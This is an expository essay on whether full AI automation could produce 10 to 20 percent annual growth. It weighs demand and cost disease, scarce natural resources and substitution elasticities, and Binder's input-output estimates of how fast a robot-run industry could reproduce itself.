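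GDP growth can fall even after full automation. In Trammell's model, people at first consume a single good, whose output grows by 2 percent a year. Full automation then raises productivity growth to 30 percent a year for 14 years. People have enough of the old good for the time being, so they put all the extra capacity into a new one, which ends up with 66/67 of spending. After that, output of the old good doubles every year, while output of the new one stays constant. Because the old good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, GDP grows by 100/67, or about 1.5 percent a year. This is slower than before automation, although everyone is far better off.

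Trammell does not consider this a very strong reason to expect slow growth. He thinks it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10 percent. Riedel objects that the model's result comes from its assumptions about what people want and has little to do with automation or new goods. He expects rapid growth as long as some people have nearly unlimited ambitions, such as building planet-sized computers.

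The model also leaves out investment, since people in it consume everything immediately. Much of the output in an industrial boom would be factories, robots and power stations, which count toward GDP. If this investment made up half of spending and grew by 60 percent a year while the rest grew by 2 percent, GDP would grow by 31 percent.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. He argues that countries and companies would reinvest most of this output to stay competitive, and that goods prices would rise at first as investors competed for machinery. Demand would also take time to satisfy, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output.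 These are good reasons to expect goods to keep their share of spending for a while, though at about one doubling a year, output would grow tenfold in little more than three years.

Binder nevertheless does not try to convert physical output into GDP. When machines make everything, including more machines, he argues, prices change too much for the conversion to be reliable. He also considers physical output the better guide to what matters, because military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever it costs. He accepts that human services would become relatively expensive, but sees no reason why that would stop factories from multiplying. This is a good reply to the argument that cost disease rules out an industrial boom. But his annual doubling refers to physical output, and GDP could grow much more slowly.

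### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They doubt that it will produce double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. In their view, growth that fast requires five assumptions to hold at once:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on the things that machines have automated.
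3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

In other models too, growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. In the only Anthropic scenario with double-digit growth, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In Epoch AI's more optimistic simulation, growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks, but the result depends on how severely the remaining tasks hold back the rest of the economy.

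Productivity at those remaining tasks may grow slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied key sectors of the US economy and found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. The economy benefits when machines take over a task, but productivity at the tasks left to people continues to grow at the slower rate.

The second assumption is that cost disease stays mild. GDP growth depends heavily on this assumption. Under the growth formula, if automated output grew by 30 percent a year and everything else by 2 percent, GDP would grow by 4.5 percent if automated output made up 9 percent of spending and by 10 percent if it made up 29 percent. Someone who expects 4 to 5 percent growth can therefore agree with the optimists about how fast the automated sectors will grow and disagree only about their share of spending.

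The economist Diane Coyle also emphasizes demand. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), she complains that most studies of AI and growth look only at supply and few ask what the extra productivity would be for. She notes that the US economy grew by roughly 5 percent a year in the late 1990s, and credits broadband with about one percentage point of that. The baseline that Moll and Imas propose would therefore be roughly like that boom lasting 10 to 15 years.

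But their list of assumptions may be too strict. Binder assumes no new technology and still gets rapid physical growth, because an economy that can build its own workers can expand with existing methods. If the goods kept a large enough share of spending, GDP could grow by 10 percent a year without the fifth assumption.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of Moll's bet against 15 percent growth. He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not be enough to make Moll and Ho lose. They would still win if growth reached 10 percent and stayed there. Because they risk four dollars to win one, the bet is worth taking for them if they put their chance of losing below 20 percent.

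Physical inputs play a small part in this case. Under the second assumption, Moll and Imas list scarce physical inputs alongside messy jobs, relational goods and anything else that consumers want but machines cannot fully produce. A copper shortage would lower average growth, without necessarily stopping production, because buyers would spend more of their money on something whose output grows slowly. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses work by the economist Charles Jones, similarly argues that AI will not create land or natural resources, so energy and physical goods will stay scarce even if screen entertainment becomes unlimited.

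This has some precedent. According to a passage quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, the number of calculations a given sum buys has risen by more than 30 percent a year, while activities that improve more slowly have come to dominate the economy. The passage lists electricity generation and mining among these slow activities, along with repairing windows and treating broken limbs. Electricity generation and mining would no longer belong on that list if robots could build power stations and mines as quickly as they built everything else.

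## Scarce inputs in growth models

In the formula for GDP growth, a product whose output stays flat lowers growth only in proportion to its share of spending. But a shortage of that product can reduce growth far more if other industries need it as an input. Buyers spend roughly a tenth of world GDP on energy, but a world without energy would lose much more than a tenth of its output. A scarce input can slow growth slightly or stop it, depending on how easily producers can use something else instead.

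### Fixed factors, shares and substitution

In economics, a fixed factor is an input to production that investment cannot increase, such as the Earth's surface. Energy and metals are not strictly fixed, because people can build power stations and open mines. Many models still treat all natural resources as a single fixed factor, a simple but harsh assumption.

A factor share is the fraction of total income that goes to the owners of an input. In competitive markets, it also measures how much output responds to the input. If landowners receive 5 percent of income, 1 percent more land would raise output by about 0.05 percent. Eden and Kuruc, in *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, use the resource share this way to measure how much people lose when a larger population divides the same resources. The resource share covers only payments for the resource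 itself. An oil company's spending on rigs and crews is income for capital owners and workers, so the resource share is smaller than total spending on energy and materials.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is 0.5, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of copper leads firms to use about 5 percent less copper relative to their other inputs. Copper then takes a larger share of their costs, because its price rose by more than its use fell. At an elasticity of 1, the two changes cancel out and the share stays constant. Above 1, firms replace the input so readily that its share shrinks as it becomes scarcer. The elasticity is close to zero for an airline with a given fleet, which can hardly replace jet fuel, and high for a utility that can use aluminium instead of copper in its power lines.

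### Full automation with a fixed amount of land

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, derive how fast a fully automated economy could grow if one factor never increased. They call this factor land, though it can stand for any natural resource. In slightly simplified notation, output is

Y = A · F(K, L)^(1−s) · W^s

where A is total factor productivity, F combines capital K and labour L, W is land, and s is land's share of income. This form assumes an elasticity of 1 between land and everything else, so s never changes. The growth rates then obey

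g_Y = g_A + (1 − s) · g_F + s · g_W

Land does not grow, so the last term is zero. After full automation machines can do all the work, so F grows as fast as the stock of machines. If people reinvest a constant fraction of output, that stock eventually grows at the same rate as output. Replacing g_F with g_Y gives

g_Y = g_A / s

Long-run growth is productivity growth divided by the fixed factor's share. Suppose the fixed factor is land, with a 5 percent share, and better methods raise output by 1 percent. The economy can then afford 1 percent more machines, which raise output by another 0.95 percent. That pays for still more machines, and so on. The total increase in output is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 percent.

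| Productivity growth per year | Output growth, land share 5% | Output growth, land share 10% | Output growth before automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 20% | 10% | 1.5% |

The last column treats labour as fixed too. With capital's share at 33 percent, labour and land together receive 67 percent, and dividing productivity growth by 0.67 multiplies it by only about 1.5. Full automation removes the constraint from labour, by far the largest fixed factor. Total factor productivity in rich countries has grown by very roughly 0.5 to 1 percent a year in recent decades, so on these assumptions the 10 to 20 percent forecast would not require faster innovation.

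However, an economy with a small land share takes a long time to reach its long-run growth rate. Suppose people invest 27 percent of output and 6.5 percent of capital wears out each year. Both figures come from *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on Epoch AI's simulation model. Capital would then grow by 20 percent a year only if each dollar of it produced about 98 cents of output a year, compared with roughly 24 cents today. If productivity grew by 1 percent a year, the ratio of capital to output would take about 50 years to move halfway to its long-run value. Growth in the first few decades would therefore depend mainly on how much automated machines produced relative to what they cost to build.

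Trammell and Korinek accept that a fixed factor with an elasticity below 1 would eventually stop growth, even with full automation. They think this is unlikely in the foreseeable future, for three reasons. Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not rising appreciably. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so they should not hold growth back permanently as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them.

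The facts about sunlight and rare earths concern the economy's eventual size, not how quickly anyone could build the solar panels and mines. Resources' low share of income is relevant to speed, but it only measures what a little more of the resource would be worth today. It could rise steeply if everything else multiplied and the resource did not. Trammell and Korinek chose an elasticity of 1 as a middle case, rather than estimating it from data, because they thought it too optimistic to assume that resources would cause no drag.

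### What happens below an elasticity of 1

Suppose that one resource stays fixed while the supply of every other input grows without limit. Measure output, the resource R and the other inputs X so that each equals 1 today. The standard formula for a constant elasticity σ is

Y = [(1 − s) · X^ρ + s · R^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where s is the resource's share today. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term with X shrinks towards zero as X grows. Output can then never exceed (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its present level. With a 5 percent share, this ceiling is 20 times present output at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 2.7 times at 0.25.

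The resource takes a growing share of income as output approaches the ceiling:

| Output compared with today | Resource share, elasticity 0.75 | Resource share, elasticity 0.5 | Resource share, elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 times | 6% | 10% | 40% |
| 2.5 times | 7% | 13% | 78% |
| 5 times | 9% | 25% | out of reach |
| 10 times | 11% | 50% | out of reach |
| Ceiling | 8,000 times | 20 times | 2.7 times |

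At an elasticity of 0.5, producing ten times as much takes 19 times as much of every other input, and the resource becomes 100 times as expensive relative to other goods. At 0.25, a decade of 10 percent growth would take the economy almost to its ceiling. No one knows whether an elasticity measured today would stay the same over such large changes, so we shouldn't take the 8,000 figure literally. But depending on the elasticity, the same 5 percent share can allow almost unlimited growth or less than a tripling of output.

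If the supply of the resource grows, the ceiling rises with it, and long-run output growth falls to the resource's growth rate, however fast the other inputs grow. But at an elasticity of 1, growth in the resource adds to the rate in Trammell and Korinek's formula, so a resource that grows by 3 percent a year would raise long-run growth from 20 to 23 percent.

Output growth can take decades to fall to the resource's growth rate, or it can fall almost immediately. Suppose the resource grows by 5 percent a year and everything else by 20 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, output growth starts at about 19 percent, is still 17 to 18 percent after ten years, and drops below 10 percent only after 27 years. At an elasticity of 0.25, it drops below 10 percent after nine years. An economy could therefore grow at Amodei's rates for years even if one important resource grew much more slowly.

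Using a scarce resource more efficiently has the same effect as increasing its supply. If copper production grows by 5 percent a year and manufacturers get 3 percent more output from each tonne every year, output that depends on copper can grow by at most about 8 percent a year. The same arithmetic applies to every input, but an input limits growth only if it is hard to replace.

### An old dispute about capital and resources

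Economists argued about much the same question after the oil shock of 1973. In 1974, Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz published papers on whether an economy could survive on a finite stock of a resource such as oil. Solow showed that, at an elasticity of 1, consumption could stay constant forever without technological progress if capital's share of income was larger than the resource's. People would use less of the resource each year and make up for it with machines. According to *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021), most later work on growth and exhaustible resources has also assumed an elasticity of 1.

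Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who brought thermodynamics into economics, objected that machines are made of materials and need energy to run, so nobody can keep adding machines while resource use approaches zero. His former student Herman Daly compared the theory to baking a bigger cake with more cooks and a bigger oven but no more flour. When Daly revived the dispute in 1997, Stiglitz replied that such models were meant for the next 50 or 60 years, and Solow stressed that renewable resources could replace exhaustible ones.

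Georgescu-Roegen and Daly's objection holds for large reductions in resource use. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a 5 percent energy share, an economy could cut its energy use by 90 percent and keep output constant with only 13 percent more of everything else, which would be impossible in a steelworks. But Solow and Stiglitz were studying a resource that runs out, whereas supplies of energy and most metals are still growing. For the growth forecast, it is enough if output can grow somewhat faster than resource supply for a few doublings. Much of the substitution could also be of one resource for another, such as sunlight for coal, which Daly's comparison leaves out.

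### Evidence on energy

Hassler and colleagues used US data from 1949 onwards to estimate the elasticity of substitution between fossil energy and a combination of capital and labour, and found it to be about 0.02. At an elasticity of 1, energy's share of income would stay constant when its price changed. In the data, the share rises and falls almost exactly with the price, because users can hardly cut back in the short run. If the elasticity stayed at 0.02, energy's share started at 5 percent, and energy supply and efficiency did not change, extra machinery could raise output by at most about 6 percent.

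Over decades, firms can develop equipment that needs less energy. Hassler and colleagues used output, energy use and prices to calculate how energy-saving technology changed. It hardly improved between 1949 and 1973, when energy was cheap and energy use per worker rose along with output per worker. After the oil shock it improved rapidly, and energy use per worker fell while output kept growing. Their paper *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021) concludes that this response makes energy much easier to replace in the long run. The working paper version projects that energy's share of income will climb to a little below 10 percent, but would approach 100 percent without energy-saving progress.

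These results also explain how the resource share can stay fairly stable even though the short-run elasticity is far from 1. Supply and efficiency have together kept up with the rest of the economy. At 15 percent growth they might not, so the share's past stability is weak evidence that it would stay low in a boom.

The delay comes partly from how long equipment lasts. Casey (2017) also finds that the standard model of energy use conflicts with short-run US data, and proposes a "putty-clay" model instead. In such a model, designers can choose how much energy a new machine will use, but nobody can change it after the machine is built. Fast growth would then help efficiency, because more of the equipment would be new. If 6.5 percent of capital wears out each year, about 38 percent of it is less than five years old when the capital stock grows by 3 percent a year, and about 64 percent when it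 grows by 15 percent. But output would also double in those five years, so designers would have less time to find improvements during each doubling.

Energy-saving research also takes researchers away from other improvements. With the values Hassler and colleagues use in their model, moving a tenth of all research into energy saving raises energy efficiency by about 2.3 percent a year and lowers productivity growth for capital and labour only from 1.6 to 1.45 percent. If energy supply grew by 3 percent a year, GDP growth of 15 percent would require efficiency to rise by 11.7 percent a year, which the same equations imply would take almost 60 percent of research. This extrapolates far beyond the data behind the model, and the equations include no physical limit to efficiency.

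We know less about other resources. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of US estimates that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87, but we can't infer from this how easily machines could replace copper or land.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate

Erdil and Besiroglu consider scarce inputs as one of nine possible obstacles to growth of 30 percent a year. They start from the returns to scale, d, where doubling all the inputs that investment can increase multiplies output by 2^d. With no fixed factors, d would be 1, and a fixed factor with a 5 percent share lowers it to 0.95.

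Doubling the inputs also doubles the resources available for research. Erdil and Besiroglu use a return to research of 0.32, which they take from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. At that value, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If d is 0.68, the extra inputs multiply output by 2^0.68, or about 1.6, and the two effects together double it. If d is above 0.68, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, and growth keeps accelerating.

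Fixed factors would therefore need a combined share of more than 32 percent to prevent acceleration, over six times the present resource share. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.68 far below what the evidence on returns to scale suggests. But they also acknowledge that capital and land might be hard to substitute for each other. In that case, the resource share could quickly rise to 32 percent. With a fixed resource and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it reaches that level when output is 6.4 times its present level. With an elasticity of 0.25, it does so before output has doubled.

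They also use history to make a rough estimate of the chance of a new bottleneck. Economic growth has sped up roughly 30-fold since the early agricultural era, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, the limit on how fast the population can grow. Using a version of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before, they calculate a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth sped up tenfold. The same formula gives about 26 percent for a rise from 3 to 10 percent growth, and about 35 percent for a rise from 3 to 20 percent. These estimates deserve little weight because they rest on a single past event, and they cover every kind of bottleneck, not just physical resources.

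Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much further the use of specific resources could expand. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land, so they put the room for expansion at roughly a hundredfold. For energy, they compare 44,000 TW of sunlight with human energy use of 40 TW, a factor of about a thousand. Actual energy use is 20.8 TW, about half their figure, which raises the factor to about 2,100. Their figure for sunlight is too low, since roughly 90,000 TW reaches the Earth's surface. Correcting both errors strengthens their case by raising the factor to above 4,000, close to Trammell and Korinek's.

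They conclude that, even without better efficiency, a hundredfold expansion leaves enough room for explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. This is a good answer to the claim that the planet is too small, but not to the claim that energy supply cannot grow fast enough. They judge scarce inputs "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, putting the probability well below 40 percent.

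Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation doubts the 0.68 threshold. Without a major technological breakthrough, he expects the return to research to fall towards zero, which would push the threshold up towards 1. He also points out that these models behave very differently on either side of constant returns. If returns to the expandable inputs are even slightly below 1 and technology stands still, growth eventually stops.

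A fixed resource can take a long time to slow growth much, though. Suppose an economy has no technological progress, its capital initially grows by 20 percent a year after depreciation of 6.5 percent, and a fixed resource has a 5 percent share of income. At an elasticity of substitution of 1, capital growth falls to about 17 percent after capital has expanded tenfold and 14.5 percent after it has expanded a hundredfold. Hammond may be right that growth would not accelerate without limit, but 10 to 20 percent growth for a few decades does not require unlimited acceleration.

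Hammond compares AI workers with migrant labourers in Qatar, whose supply is almost unlimited, so each additional worker adds little output. The comparison fits an economy that adds workers but little else. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, machines and factories increase along with AI workers, so returns diminish only because of inputs that cannot grow. Hammond also cites Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If that amount is 1 percent of today's level, productivity growth would take a century to fall to half its present rate, which is too slow to matter much here.

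Hammond forecasts a temporary speed-up that "could be quite dramatic". He struggles to imagine sustained 30 percent growth, but does not rule out 10 or 20 percent. Apart from quoting Ian Morris on resources, he bases his case on research, demand and institutions, so it gives little support to the objection that physical limits constrain growth.

### Natural resources in Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI's simulation model predicts some of the fastest growth in this literature. The default version predicted growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI's researchers considered far too aggressive. They then added three obstacles, none involving natural resources: companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who cannot change jobs. Even with all three, the model predicts 12 percent growth once AI can perform 40 percent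 of tasks.

The model does have a place for one. In *GATE*, the production function includes a fixed factor that can stand for land or natural resources:

Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

Here T is the work done by people and AI, K is capital, F is the fixed factor and μ is its share. The default value of μ is zero, which removes the fixed factor. Users can raise it to at most 0.3, but the formula still assumes an elasticity of 1, so the resource can never become the bottleneck that the physical objection describes. The model's double-digit growth rates therefore do not show whether there would be enough energy, metal or land.

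*GATE* also limits how much computing the world can do, because computers give off heat. The default limit lets computers use power equal to 1 percent of what the Earth radiates, or about 1,600 TW, which is 76 times humanity's current energy use. The model does not require anyone to build the power stations to supply it.

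## How fast an automated industry could reproduce itself

Early growth in a fully automated economy depends mainly on how much machines produce relative to their cost. Each dollar of capital today yields about 24 cents of output a year on average, but that average includes houses, shops and offices, which would not help build more factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) uses detailed US statistics to calculate how fast the industries that make machines, materials and energy could multiply on their own. This bears directly on premise 2, because an automated industry would also have to copy power stations, mines and smelters.

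### A two-industry example

The calculation starts from input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could remobilise.

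Imagine an economy with only two industries. Machine shops build machines, and power stations use the same kind of machine to generate electricity. Robots do all the work, and nobody consumes anything. To build one machine a year, this economy needs half a machine in the shops and one unit of electricity, which takes another 1.5 machines in the power stations. Each machine built per year therefore requires two machines already in place. With 100 machines, 25 in the shops and 75 in the power stations, the economy builds 50 new ones in a year. If 10 percent of the old ones wear out, it ends the year with 140 and has grown by 40 percent. As a formula:

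g = 1 / (b + a · c) − δ

where b is the number of machines the shops need for each machine they build per year, a is the electricity used per machine, c is the number of machines needed to generate a unit of electricity per year, and δ is the fraction that wears out.

A problem in one industry slows the whole economy. If generating electricity took twice as many machines, growth would fall from 40 to 19 percent, even though the shops worked as well as before. Growth also depends on how the machines are divided between industries. If the economy starts with 50 machines in each industry, the shops could build 100 machines a year, but there is only enough electricity for 33, so the economy grows by 23 percent in the first year. If all the new machines go to the power stations, growth is 32 percent in the second year and about 40 percent in the third.

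These figures assume that new machines start work at the end of the year. If each starts as soon as it is ready, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.4 a year, which multiplies it by e^0.4, or 1.49, each year. Binder's rates are also continuous, so a rate of 0.59 means growth of 80 percent a year.

With hundreds of industries, the same condition becomes

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of every industry. A·x is the materials and services they use up, D·x is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and g·B·x is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The maximum self-reproduction rate is the largest g at which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. John von Neumann worked out how to find it, and his method is now in textbooks. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* provides code for a more general version.

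### Binder's calculation

Binder used 398 industries from the latest detailed US tables, which cover 2017. He added official figures on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out, and included the roads, water systems and public power companies that industry depends on. He assumed no consumption, no foreign trade and no new technology apart from automation. If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, output could grow 84 percent a year, equivalent to a continuously compounded rate of 0.61.

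In an economy growing at its maximum rate, machinery would rise from 1 percent of output today to 17 percent, construction from 5 to 20 percent, and basic metals from under 1 to about 7 percent.

The robots and computers that replace workers add to the cost of an automated industry. Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people by running almost around the clock. At $30 an hour, that work would cost about $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. For the AI that controls it, he uses the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. An eight-chip server, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could then replace about 130 workers. These costs lower the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56. If robots and computing each cost ten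 times as much, the rate falls to 0.33, which is still 39 percent a year.

Most plants stand idle for part of the week. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency, with staff working around the clock and realistic maintenance stops. At that level of use, each machine produces more per year, which raises the rate after robot and computing costs to 0.79. The rate would be 1.26 if every plant ran all 168 hours of the week. Binder expects a robot economy's rate to fall between the two.

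Binder then doubles the capital needed for mining and drilling to allow for poorer ore and more expensive energy, which lowers the rate to 0.70. He also allows for the time between making a piece of capital and putting it to use, one month for equipment and six months for structures, which lowers the rate further to 0.59. Six months corresponds to a project that takes a year, because builders add materials gradually and the average piece sits unused for about half the construction time. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

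Finally, people consume part of the output. Binder uses a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later, and gets a rate of 0.32. This requires the economy to reinvest slightly more than half of what is left after replacing worn-out equipment. That is a lot by present standards, since Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace old equipment. But the return on investment would also be far higher than it is now.

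| Assumptions added in turn | Continuous rate, emergency utilisation | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per year at present utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 134% | 10 months | 84% |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 120% | 11 months | 75% |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 101% | 12 months | 67% |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 80% | 14 months | 57% |
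| Consumption | 0.32 | 38% | 26 months | 26% |

Even the lowest figure, 26 percent a year, is above Amodei's range. The third step looks too favourable, since Binder's own estimates for an economy that runs entirely on solar power and batteries are well below 0.70. But the results exceed 10 or 20 percent by a wide margin.

The free-labour calculation also gives high rates outside the United States. Binder repeated it for 18 members of the OECD with coarser data. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers unreliable, the rates ran from 0.39 in Germany, or 48 percent a year, to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54.

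Binder considers all of these rates conservative, because they keep production methods designed for human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes offices, driver's cabs, payroll departments and other things a factory without people would not need. With separate delays for each industry, this alone raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. He then brings average plants closer to the standard of the best, and replaces some durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Durability is worth very little if the economy doubles every year, because the economy then grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine.

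Binder also considers a return to older production methods. The US rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced workers with machines and used more capital for each unit of output. If robot labour is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of it. With all these changes, his central estimate is a rate between 1 and 2, which means doubling every four to eight months.

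This higher range is much less secure. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate how far engineers could cut the durability of each kind of equipment, and he acknowledges that no measurements support these estimates. He also extrapolates from evidence on small wage changes to a fall of about 92 percent in the cost of labour. The forecast of 10 to 20 percent growth does not depend on any of this.

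### If mining and drilling became much harder

Physical scarcity usually appears first as higher costs. Miners dig more rock for the same amount of metal, and drillers go deeper for the same amount of oil. To test how much this could slow growth, Binder assumed that these industries need more capital per unit of output. The table converts his results to annual growth rates, assuming emergency utilisation and before accounting for delays and consumption.

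| Capital needed per unit of output | Only oil and gas affected | Only copper, nickel, lead and zinc affected | All mining and drilling affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 120% | 120% | 120% |
| 2 times | 108% | 119% | 100% |
| 5 times | 79% | 118% | 65% |
| 10 times | 51% | 116% | 38% |
| 20 times | 26% | 112% | 18% |

If all mining and drilling needed 20 times as much capital as today, the continuous growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.166, equivalent to 18 percent a year. Most of the drop comes from oil and gas, because they use far more capital than metal mining. Copper mining could become extremely expensive without slowing the machine economy much, as long as copper remained available at some price. Binder expects copper and similar metals to need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings.

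The 18 percent is a maximum that leaves out consumption. If people consumed the same share of output as in Binder's main estimate, growth would be about 9 percent a year after allowing roughly for delays, just below Amodei's range. On the same assumptions, growth would be about 18 percent if mines and wells needed ten times as much capital instead of twenty. The forecast could therefore hold with a tenfold increase in the capital needed at every mine and well, but probably not with a twentyfold one.

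Binder's test changes only the amount of capital, but poorer ore also takes more energy to process, and new mines may take longer to open than he allows for. He also assumes that spending more always produces more. If a metal ran out and nothing could replace it, the growth rate would depend on the remaining supply, however much equipment the miners had. Still, the test shows that a steep rise in the cost of raw materials need not hold growth below 10 percent. Mining and drilling are a small part of what an automated industry would have to build, so their costs can rise a lot before they dominate the total.

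### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth, with many shops, offices and hospitals but few machine-tool factories. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to change the mix, from the moment of full automation. It assumes that a planner decides which industries to expand, subject to the capacity of each, and cannot cut anyone's present consumption. Net foreign trade stays at its present level, so additional production has to come from domestic industry. This rules out the kind of ore imports that helped China grow, although the tables don't show whether the country has enough ore of its own.

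Machinery and metal production double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy is the slowest of the important industries to double. It is already large, so there is less spare capacity elsewhere to redirect towards it, and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder considers energy output the best single measure of the economy's physical size, because everything else needs energy.

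At emergency utilisation and with no delays, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. Consumption and construction time lengthen this. The table shows the first doubling time under different assumptions and the average annual growth each implies.

| Maximum share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years (31%) | 4.3 years (17%) | 5.8 years (13%) |
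| 30% | 3.8 years (20%) | 5.3 years (14%) | 6.7 years (11%) |

Binder thinks four to five years is the most plausible time for the first doubling, which means average growth of 15 to 19 percent a year. That is very close to the range Amodei suggested, although they used entirely different methods. Growth would start below this average and then speed up. With half of output reinvested and a half-year delay, the second doubling would take 2.3 years, an average growth rate of 35 percent a year.

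These are growth rates for physical output, and GDP could grow faster or more slowly depending on what people buy. But even if energy use rose in proportion to GDP, the slowest case in the table would provide enough energy for GDP growth of 10 percent, and a case with growth of 15 percent or more would provide enough for the middle of Amodei's range.

Tearing down existing buildings and equipment to reuse the parts would save a few months at most, because most of the $50 trillion of fixed assets in Binder's model is either in use or, like housing, of little value to a factory.

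The amount investors put in at the start also has a limited effect on how soon output doubles. In a simpler model by Binder, investors use part of GDP to set up a separate automated industry that reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13 percent of GDP a year, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 little more than doubles the time because earlier machines build most of the machines.

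These estimates are too optimistic in one respect, because they start from a mature automated economy in which robots already know how to build factories quickly. The first projects would be slow, and investors might take time to commit. But much of the shift towards machinery and power could happen before automation is complete.

### Whether robots can do the work

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the forecaster Vasco Grilo (2026) accepts that an industrial explosion is possible but adds that Binder's analyses "say very little about its likelihood". Grilo is right, because Binder calculates what would follow from full automation without estimating when it will happen or whether people would use it to grow as fast as they could. If the assumptions are physically realistic, Binder's calculations answer the argument that physical limits rule out annual growth of 10 to 20 percent, but they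 don't show that such growth is probable.

Full automation is the assumption furthest from present conditions. At a plant near Mount Fuji that the Japanese company FANUC has run since 2001, robots assemble more FANUC robots around the clock, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). But assembly is only the last step in making a robot. To reproduce themselves fully, robots would also have to mine the ore, make the steel and chips, and build and repair the plant.

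Binder argues that automated industry mostly lacks intelligence. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but people had to program every movement. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Newer robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes after training on recordings of people operating them. Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also control a suitable machine.

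His examples show that machines can do skilled physical work, but not that they can do most of it at a competitive speed. He points out that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not go. He also says that current AI is not close to doing everything a human worker can, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

The price of robots is a smaller problem. Full-size humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, largely because companies make so few of them. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Binder's case with tenfold costs corresponds to $300,000 per robot and still allows growth of 39 percent a year, before accounting for mining costs, delays and consumption. The result would be the same for a $30,000 robot that worked at a tenth of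 the assumed speed, if computing also cost ten times as much. Robots would have to be much worse or more expensive than that to hold growth below 20 percent by themselves.

The transition also requires a plausible number of robots. In the model, the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. At $30,000 each, the first 20 million would cost $600 billion. As a check, Binder cites an Epoch AI analysis of the supply of robot parts, which found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly soared.

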